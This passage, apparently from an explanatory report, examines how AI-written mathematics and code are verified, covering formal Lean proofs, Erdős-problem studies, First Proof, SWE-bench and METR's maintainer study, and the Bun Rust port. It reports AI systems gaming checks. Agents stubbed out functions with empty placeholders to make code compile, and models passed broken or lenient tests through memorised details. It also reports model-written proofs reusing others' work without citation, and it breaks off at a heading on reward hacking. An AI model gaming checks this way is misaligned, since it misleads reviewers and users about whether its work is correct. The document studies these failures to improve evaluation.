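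Formalising some proofs was worth the effort even before AI systems could help. In 2020, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked people working on formalisation to check one of his proofs, because nobody else knew the area well enough. They confirmed it after half a year. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) uses case studies to argue that it is often feasible for authors to include formal proofs with their papers.

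AI systems have since taken over much of the writing. Most recent contributions to Formal Conjectures involve AI tools, and Alpöge and Claude's main work on the Riemann hypothesis seems to have taken weeks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of that work to 6 October. At van Doorn's rate, a person could not have written 17 million lines in a lifetime. The published accounts do not include the cost of the computing, so it is hard to say what a similar proof would cost someone else.

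People still have to write or check the definitions. If a field's basic concepts are missing from Mathlib, a team has to add them before it can state its problem. An error in a definition is more serious than one in a proof, because the kernel won't detect it.

### Whether a proof is complete if nobody understands it

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as giving the highest degree of certainty and also "imparting understanding". On this view, a formal proof that nobody can follow provides only the certainty. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" about the result but also found it "slightly unsatisfying".

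Mathematicians value a proof that settles a famous problem partly because its methods may solve other problems. The Clay Institute chose its seven problems in the hope that solving them would require such methods. Nobody can reuse an idea in a 17-million-line formal proof until someone finds and explains it.

A formal proof lets mathematicians know that a result is correct before they understand why. Referees have to understand an ordinary proof to find out whether it is right, but a computer can check a formal one. If there were a formal proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, mathematicians could treat the many results that assume it as proved, even if they didn't understand why it is true. They could also study the new argument without worrying that they would find a mistake after years of work.

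For Erdős problem 728, the explanation came after the formal proof and was still useful. Sothanaphan turned the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics, which other people could then work with. Terence Tao noticed that the method could prove a stronger result. Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work used similar ideas, extended that work to reach comparable results. Changes to the argument also solved Erdős problems 729 and 401.

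But that argument fits in a short paper and uses methods that specialists already knew. Explaining the Riemann proof will probably take far longer, and the proof may have no short version. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has published a draft that explains some of its methods, and Alpöge plans to write up the proof himself.

Once people have checked a theorem's statement and several kernels have accepted its proof, no more review is needed to establish that the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use the proof's ideas still has to wait for people to explain them.

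## Proofs written in ordinary language

AI systems write most of their mathematics in prose, as in an ordinary research paper. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open language models, notes that people can evaluate a construction or formalise a proof, but that most model-written mathematics comes with no such check.

Prose proofs are much easier to produce than formal ones. Formalising one research paper can require hundreds of interdependent definitions and lemmas, and changing one can break others elsewhere in the formalisation. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents for this work. The agents formalised seven theorems from two papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total, while a commercial agent failed on both papers. OpenAI and Alpöge have since produced far longer Lean proofs, but those were for two of the most famous problems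 in mathematics.

A prose proof has no exact checker because each reader has to decide whether the steps it leaves out are safe. Suppose a proof contains the sentence "since *f* is continuous, it has a largest value". This is true if *f* is defined on the numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints. Without the endpoints it can be false, because *f*(*x*) = *x* gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. Lean would reject this step without a proof that the domain includes both endpoints. A human reader has to remember to check, and the domain may have been specified ten pages earlier.

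A language model can also review a proof by reading it, but it can miss gaps too, especially in its own work. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), AI agents that reviewed their own proofs rejected 3 of 831. A fresh AI reviewer then checked 206 of the proofs that had passed and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

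### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an agent for mathematical research, built on the model Gemini Deep Think. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes a loop with three parts:

1. A generator writes a proposed solution in prose.
2. An AI checker reads the solution and looks for errors.
3. A reviser corrects the errors, and the checker reads the new version.

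In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The AI checker passed answers to 212 of them. A first round of human reading cut these to 27, which mathematicians then examined more closely. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, leaving 200 with a clear verdict.

| Stage | Number | Graded answers per result |
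|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | |
| Answers the AI checker passed | 212 | |
| Answers with a clear grade | 200 | |
| Technically correct | 63 | 3.2 |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 15 |
| Seemingly new | 4 | 50 |

The other 137 graded answers had serious flaws. The checker's precision was therefore 31.5% counting all technically correct answers, and 6.5% counting only those that answered the question Erdős asked. At two hours per review, the 200 answers would take 400 hours, or about 31 hours for each meaningfully correct answer and 100 for each new one. Review times probably varied a good deal, because a reader can stop at the first fatal error but has to work through a correct proof to the end.

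The AI checker saved work. Without it, people would have had to read 700 answers, or about 54 for each meaningfully correct one if the checker rejected no good answers. The published figures cover only the answers that passed, so it is unclear whether the checker rejected any good ones.

Most of the 13 problems in Aletheia's result of 13 out of 700 already had a solution in the literature, and two of the four new results settled only part of a problem. So 13 out of 700 should not be read as its success rate at proving open problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, notes that the Aletheia study separates contributions that draw on existing literature from other kinds of progress.

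### Technically correct and meaningfully correct

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers were valid arguments that did not address the intended question. Usually the problem's wording on the website allowed an easier reading, as with the loophole in Erdős problem 728.

Problem 654 was a borderline case. The question is whether, given *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on a horizontal line and half on a vertical one, in pairs placed symmetrically about the crossing. Each point is then equally far from both members of every pair on the other line, so it has at most about three quarters of *n* different distances to the others. The answer is therefore no.

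This is correct for the wording on the website. But in earlier papers, Erdős and a co-author had also required that no three points lie on a straight line, which rules out Aletheia's arrangement. Aletheia's output also mentioned this version, but gave a wrong answer to it. Feng and colleagues counted the result as a solution to part of the problem.

A prose answer can interpret the problem in any way the wording allows, unlike a Lean proof of a fixed statement. Reviewers therefore have to check the interpretation behind every prose answer as well as its logic.

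Reviewers also have to decide how much repair an answer can need and still pass. Aletheia's solution to problem 652 relied on a theorem that Feng and colleagues could not find in the paper it cited. A later paper by the same mathematicians contains a similar theorem with different exponents. The researchers substituted the correct theorem, and the argument still worked. A strict reviewer could fairly have failed the original answer. Reviewers who accepted wrong citations would eventually accept a proof in which the real theorem is too weak. On problem 1051, graders split four to one over an answer with a minor error, and one of the researchers later formalised the solution in Lean.

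### Finding out whether a result is new

Once reviewers accept an answer as correct and relevant, someone has to check whether it is already known. Feng and colleagues found this the hardest part of the work. An earlier solution may use different terms, appear as a remark in a paper on another subject, or answer a more general question without mentioning Erdős.

Such verdicts are provisional. Within a week of first posting the paper, the researchers had moved problem 935 from the new solutions to the rediscoveries. The abstract still gives five new solutions, but the detailed results support four, as does Liu's count. Liu gives a more embarrassing example from the same month. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved problem 397, which turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

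Volunteers do much of this searching. Sothanaphan describes one, known as KoishiChan, who has often found earlier solutions to problems that people believed AI had solved. KoishiChan found none for problem 728. Failing to find an earlier solution makes it more likely that a result is new but doesn't prove it, so there is no clear point at which to stop searching.

Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces an argument from its training data without naming the source. The person who publishes the answer may not know there is anyone to credit.

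A formal proof does not establish whether a paper properly cites the work it uses. According to Liu, all ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, came with Lean proofs. OpenAI said in its press release that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But specialists who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

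### First Proof

First Proof is a project by research mathematicians to test AI systems on problems from their own work. The organisers know the answers but have never published them, so a model can't copy a solution from its training data, and referees know that a solution exists.

In the first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. Nobody graded the answers formally. Liu reports that experts who reviewed the answers from OpenAI's internal model judged about five correct, and that most assessors accepted Aletheia's answers to six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much people had helped.

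*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited thirty referees, three for each problem. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from university teams, giving each system 24 hours for ten new problems. One system returned no answer to one problem, which left 39 submissions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three referees judged each submission.

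| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach |

The first two grades counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. The organisers told unsure referees to call the revisions minor if they would trust a specialist to correct the error without checking the correction themselves. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires a prediction about another mathematician, which no program could compute from the text.

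Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that received a passing grade. Two others each had at least one solution graded "major revisions". No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system got six or seven problems basically right.

With two or three referees for each of 39 submissions, the round needed between 78 and 117 reports, or 11 to 17 for each problem solved. This is close to Aletheia's 15 reviews per meaningfully correct answer, although the two studies are hard to compare because First Proof used several referees per answer and tried four systems on each problem. Its organisers had also dropped problems that were too easy to derive from existing papers. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that referees have to repeat all this work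 for every new system.

According to the reports, the AI solutions took effort to review partly because they often covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. That step was justified by "standard arguments" or by a citation to a paper that did not contain the claim. A referee therefore can't judge the hardest step by the care taken over the rest.

A pass also didn't mean that a journal would accept the solution, because the organisers told referees to grade any correct and comprehensible solution "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations. Three systems solved the second problem by adapting a published proof by the mathematician who had set it. Several of the submissions reused his phrasing, terms and labels without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. By contrast, one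 system solved a problem about random equations by a new method that impressed the referees.

### One result with nine readers

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. More exactly, for every positive *ε*, it should stay below *n* to the power 1 + *ε* once *n* is large enough.

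On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. The disproof uses tools from algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with more pairs at unit distance than the conjecture allows. Because the conjecture is about all large *n*, no single set can contradict it. The result needs a general proof, which the model wrote in prose.

Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published an explanation of it. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal because its method is new. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions of this and two other famous problems a watershed for AI in mathematical research. Many experts already knew the problem, so they could judge the result's importance, and some had good reason to read the proof. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions Jacob Tsimerman, who had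 once tried to disprove the conjecture.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. An unreleased model had written them during an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. They include claimed results on well-known problems, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

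About half the manuscripts were unverified at release, according to Liu. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error in one proof and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. Some of the revisions only clarified conditions, but the true error rate could be much higher than 2.4% because the count includes only problems that people had found within days. OpenAI says that proofs without a Lean version may contain errors.

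Checking the rest would take about 14,400 hours if half of the manuscripts need two referees each and each referee needs 20 hours. That is seven years of full-time work by people with the right specialities. Giving each of the 372 families nine readers, as with the unit distance result, would require more than 3,300 reader assignments.

OpenAI did not arrange refereeing on that scale before the release. It consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, about how to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the panel confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible,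 since Engadget also writes that mathematicians still need to assess the results.

Outsiders have done much of the checking so far, on parts of the collection they chose. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 of the families. It classes 19 as having a formal version of the main result, but this is based on which files are present, and nobody compiled the files for the classification. It also assesses whether each family depends on other OpenAI papers and whether it cites its closest predecessor. Liu reports that his group's AI reviewer, OSVerify, found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints.

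Reviewers can decide what to check first by looking at which results other papers depend on. If ten manuscripts use a lemma from an eleventh, an error in that lemma can invalidate all ten, so a referee should check the lemma before any of them.

### Who should pay for the checking

Critics of mass releases argue that a company gets the publicity on the day of the announcement and leaves the reading to others. Liu asks colleagues not to produce "piles of AI slop in areas you do not understand". *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that even a very reliable system would create this burden. It gives the example of an AI that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. Someone who wants to use them still has to read all 100, because nothing marks the wrong one. If each paper takes 20 hours to read, 250 people would need a full eight-hour day to read one day's output.

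That essay also calls any system with a nonzero error rate unusable, which is too strong, because mathematicians make errors too. *K2-Horizon*'s developers built a test for AI reviewers from corrections that authors had made to their own preprints. The ordinary system works because writing a paper takes a person weeks or months, which keeps the number of papers roughly in proportion to the number of people who can referee them, and because authors put their reputations at risk. A model that needs three hours per result removes the limit on the number of papers, and crediting manuscripts only to "OpenAI" weakens the risk to reputation.

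The case for early release is that no company can do all the checking alone. It may have no specialist in a given field, and outsiders would not treat its approval as independent. Publication also exposes errors quickly, as the withdrawals on the second day showed. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the advisory group described the release as the start of a process in which people need time to understand the work and connect it to existing mathematics. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences for this. It also records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

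The arguments for early release apply more to understanding and significance than to correctness. A producer can pay for a Lean version or independent referees before it publishes, and one published check spares every later reader from repeating it. If ten groups each spend 20 hours confirming the same proof before they build on it, they use 200 hours where 20 might have been enough. The proof may also go unchecked because each group assumes that another has checked it. A producer can also search the literature before publishing, although specialists will still find sources that it missed.

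First Proof shows one way to pay for expert review without letting the companies choose their own referees. OpenAI and Anthropic made unrestricted donations. The organisers used money from companies for costs such as modest research funding for each referee, and the editors took none of it as pay. But this arrangement doesn't create more experts, and if a field has only twenty specialists, they can't referee a hundred new papers a month, however much they are paid.

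Producers could also make the reading easier by disclosing more. OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried, which answers Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures. But it did not publish its prompts or the computing time for individual problems, both of which the advisory group had recommended disclosing. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, said that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can run the model themselves.

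Some of the harm falls on people who never read the manuscripts. In September 2026, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that mathematicians may respond by no longer sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science. Less sharing would also make AI proofs harder to review, because referees rely on knowing what others in their field are working on.

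## Code checked by tests

Code is easier to check than a prose proof, because a program can run it and compare the output with the right answer. But each test covers only the inputs that someone chose. Software maintainers also care about things that don't show up in the output, such as whether the next programmer can follow the code.

### How a bug report becomes a checker

Open-source projects keep public records of their bugs. A user describes a problem in an *issue*, and someone proposes a change to the code in a *pull request*, often with new tests. A *maintainer*, one of the people who run the project, then decides whether to merge the change into the main version.

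SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turns these records into checkers. Each problem is an issue that someone has already fixed in one of 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the check works:

1. The AI agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. The agent changes the code.
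3. The checker runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to see whether the problem is gone.
4. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to see whether the agent has broken anything else.
5. The change counts as correct if every test passes.

The project's programmers have already written these tests, so the method needs little new human work. But they wrote the tests with a particular fix in mind, and an agent may fix the problem differently.

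### A wrong fix that passes and a right one that fails

Suppose a website splits a list of items into pages. A user reports that 10 items at 5 per page produce three pages, the last of them empty. The old code divided the items by the page size, dropped the remainder and always added 1. This five-line version is correct:

```
def page_count(items, per_page):
    full_pages = items // per_page
    if items % per_page > 0:
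        return full_pages + 1
    return full_pages
```

Here `//` divides and drops the remainder, and `%` gives the remainder. An agent might instead write a shorter version that rounds `items / per_page` to the nearest whole number.

| Call | Old code | Correct version | Rounding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `page_count(10, 5)` | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| `page_count(9, 5)` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `page_count(11, 5)` | 3 | 3 | 2 |

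If the project tests only the first two calls, the rounding version passes. But with 11 items, it leaves no page for the last one. The old code got this case right, so the change adds a bug.

Tests can also fail the correct version. Suppose the project's programmer moved the `if` condition into a separate function, `has_partial_page`, and the test file starts by importing that function. The five-line version has no such function, so the tests stop with an error before they check any page counts. OpenAI found a real case in a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, where the tests import a function named `get_annotation` that appears nowhere in the issue.

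### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared such tests with the judgement of maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI picked in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 from the original benchmark.

Four active maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 of the 500 problems. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for corrections. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews high quality.

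METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes were written by AI, though they may have guessed the source of some from their style. Knowing the source can affect reviewers' judgement. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed a project's automatic checks without asking for an explanation. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher.

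The maintainers would have merged between a third and a half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejections had more to do with the reviewers than with the code. To estimate how many, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated these changes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably about details.

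METR then divided every merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On average, the models scored 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests before this adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

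The adjusted figure is the right one for comparing AI-written code with human code, but someone planning review time needs the unadjusted figure, because a reviewer who rejects a good change for a debatable reason has still spent time on it. If a third to a half of the changes that pass the tests get merged, each merged change takes two to three reviews on average.

The 68% is itself uncertain by about 13 points either way, because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's error margins leave this out. The gap also varied a good deal between projects:

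| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 |

With one reviewer each for Sphinx and pytest, nobody can tell whether pytest has higher standards or just a stricter maintainer.

### Why they rejected changes that passed

METR's maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- **Code quality:** the code was too long, or it ignored the project's conventions.
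- **Damage elsewhere:** the change fixed the issue but broke other code.
- **Core functionality:** the change did not fix the issue, or had bugs of its own.

More tests could have caught many problems of the last two kinds, such as the missing case of 11 items. These problems are ordinary false passes. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR described basic functional errors as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. No number of tests on the output would have caught the problems with code quality.

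The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had functional errors. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would have failed the tests with earlier models had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and got no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. The reviews were also not fully realistic, since the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally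 expect in a pull request, and this helped the AI systems.

The study also suggests that the gap is growing, with scores from maintainers rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests. This result is weak, because the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

Maintainers also merge changes they should reject. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that AI agents claimed would make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower on its main workload. Nearly half altered the software's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Most of the tests that came with the merged changes also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown an improvement. Timing the code, as the Shopify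 search did, would have assessed speed more reliably than these reviewers did.

### Newer models

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has said that even large performance gaps close quickly at the current rate of progress. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with models from 2026, but two benchmarks from that year address similar questions.

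Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) explains that the scoring separates "blockers", which would stop a maintainer from merging a change, from lesser matters such as style and readability. Blockers include poor performance and edits that go beyond the task. Hyrax (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the hardest tasks in June 2026, at 13.4%. The maintainers wrote the criteria, but another automatic checker scored the results. Cognition also sells coding agents, so it has an interest in what the benchmark rewards.

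Snorkel AI (2026) reports results on Senior SWE-Bench, which counts "tasteful" solutions. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced tasteful solutions to 33 tasks (34.7%). The sets of tasks differed, and between them the models succeeded on 55. A team that ran all three could therefore have had tasteful solutions to about 58% of the tasks, but only if it could reliably recognise them.

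Neither score is comparable with METR's "half", because both count every task, including those where the code didn't work. But they suggest that, on difficult tasks, the strongest models of mid-2026 still often wrote code that fell short of a maintainer's standards.

Some objections have little to do with the code. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers rejected changes because, among other reasons, they saw no value in them, the contributor had ignored the project's AI policy, or the changes simply looked AI-generated. Better models won't remove all of these objections, so a team that sends AI-written changes to other people's projects needs to find out beforehand whether those projects accept them.

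### Errors in the tests themselves

METR's study mainly concerned tests that let bad changes through. OpenAI's two audits in 2026 mostly found tests that rejected good ones.

In February, OpenAI reported on 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked any flaw they found. They judged 59.4% of the problems, or 82, to be seriously flawed:

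| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for behaviour that the issue does not describe | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem of the second kind, the original pull request fixed three bugs in a function from the mathematics library SymPy. The benchmark's description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but still failed the tests.

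The share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model kept failing. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the unaudited ones. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed.

METR assumed that any change that failed the tests would also have failed review. To support this, it had maintainers look at 31 failed changes to 27 issues, and they found acceptable changes for only one issue. If the tests wrongly rejected many more than that, METR's estimate of a 24-point gap between tests and maintainers is too high. The share of *passing* changes that maintainers turned down would stay the same, since METR measured it directly.

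A model can also pass flawed tests by using details it has memorized. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

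In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken.

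The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every other task would reach only 70%. So the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because their tests were too lenient or because it guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Both audits looked closely at failed attempts, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but not lenient ones, because a wrong solution that passes leaves no failure to investigate. The engineers named low test coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the AI agents found. The real figure could be higher, since the engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

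At five reviews per task, the 286 tasks received 1,430 reviews, all of which examined the checker rather than a model's code. This is a lot of work for one benchmark, but every later run benefits from it. A company that trains a model on thousands of such tasks has the same reason to audit them, because a lenient test rewards bad code each time the task is used in training.

### The port of Bun

Tests did much more of the checking when Bun moved from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and does several related jobs. Users download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and the team kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems.

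In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The post discloses that Sumner has an interest in the result, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

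Several things made Bun's test suite a strong checker:

- The team had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against the Zig version and the Rust version.
- It was large. On Linux, it had 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million separate comparisons.
- It existed before the port, so nobody had shaped it to suit the new code.
- The goal was to keep the same behaviour. The old program supplied the right answer in most cases, and nobody had to decide what a new feature should do.

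SWE-bench has few of these advantages. Its tests check a new piece of behaviour, which a short issue may describe badly.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. When the agents first ran the compiler on the new code, it reported about 16,000 errors, which they used as a list of things to fix. They then did the same with failing tests. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

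When told to make the code compile, some of the agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner changed the AI reviewers' instructions rather than repairing the placeholders by hand. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. He spent most of his time on this kind of work, reading the agents' output for recurring mistakes and changing the instructions that had caused them.

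He also read much of the new code next to the old. Before merging it, he checked that the tests were running, because a skipped test can look like a passing one. The agents had not deleted or skipped any.

### What Bun's tests missed

By the time of Sumner's post in July, the team knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, all since fixed. One of them came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. It called a function inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch their own mistakes. Zig's assertion runs in every version of the program, but the Rust assertion that replaced it is left out of the version that users get, along with the function call inside it. As a result, part of Bun's development server broke for users but worked in the programmers' debugging builds.

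Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, doubts that the tests were good enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be sufficient for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley has an interest here too, since Sumner's post argues that Bun is better in Rust than in Zig, and the Zig and Bun teams had fallen out.

He is right that passing the tests shows only that the two versions agree on the behavior the tests cover. But Rust's compiler also checks every path through the code, including paths that no test takes, for memory errors, which made up many of the old bugs. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer must do some of this checking. The compiler also can't detect when a translation has changed the program's meaning, as with the assertion. "Unreviewed" is too strong as well, because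 AI reviewers checked the code and Sumner read some of it, though no person has read all of it.

The best evidence so far comes from use. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since 17 June, and Willison found traces of it in his own installation. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Before the first stable release for everyone else, later in the summer, the team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and ran Bun's parsers on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 further fixes that people reviewed. So passing the tests took 11 days, and the team spent at least another two months looking for problems the tests had missed.

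Other teams may not be able to repeat Bun's rewrite. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists three requirements: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on computing without knowing how well the rewrite will work. Many old programs that would benefit from a port have few tests, and their original programmers have often left. A team in that position could have agents write tests against the old program first, but people would still have to decide which of its odd behaviours users depend on.

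### Specifications that cover every input

A stronger check replaces the chosen inputs with a *specification*, an exact statement of what the code must do, and requires a formal proof, in a language such as Lean, that the code meets it in every case. For `page_count`, with whole numbers and at least one item per page, two conditions are enough:

- items ≤ pages × per_page, so every item has a place
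- pages × per_page < items + per_page, so no page is empty

The rounding version fails because two pages of five can't hold 11 items. Any correct version can pass, no matter how the programmer named or arranged its functions. This removes both errors in the earlier example.

People have to get the specification right, as they do with the formal statement of a theorem. Without the second condition, a program that puts every item on its own page would pass. Writing that condition as (pages − 1) × per_page < items looks equivalent, but would make the checker reject every correct program. Lean treats 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so no answer would satisfy this version for an empty list.

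A specification of `page_count` takes two lines, but one for Bun would have to describe the JavaScript language, several network protocols and the rules for installing packages. A team could instead try to prove that the new version always behaves like the old one, but then it would have to reproduce the old bugs or list each exception. Rust's compiler doesn't need a separate specification for each program because it checks a few rules about memory that are the same for all of them. For most software, a full specification makes sense only for small parts where a mistake would do serious harm, such as code that handles encryption or payments. A maintainer would still have to judge whether the code is readable and belongs in the project.

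## How search exploits errors in the checker

A search can raise the share of wrong answers that an unchanged checker passes, from 2% to 75% in the example below. The search keeps or reinforces whatever passes, so mistakes that the checker catches become rarer and mistakes that it misses become more common. An audit of early results therefore mostly covers mistakes that the model will soon stop making.

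### What counts as reward hacking

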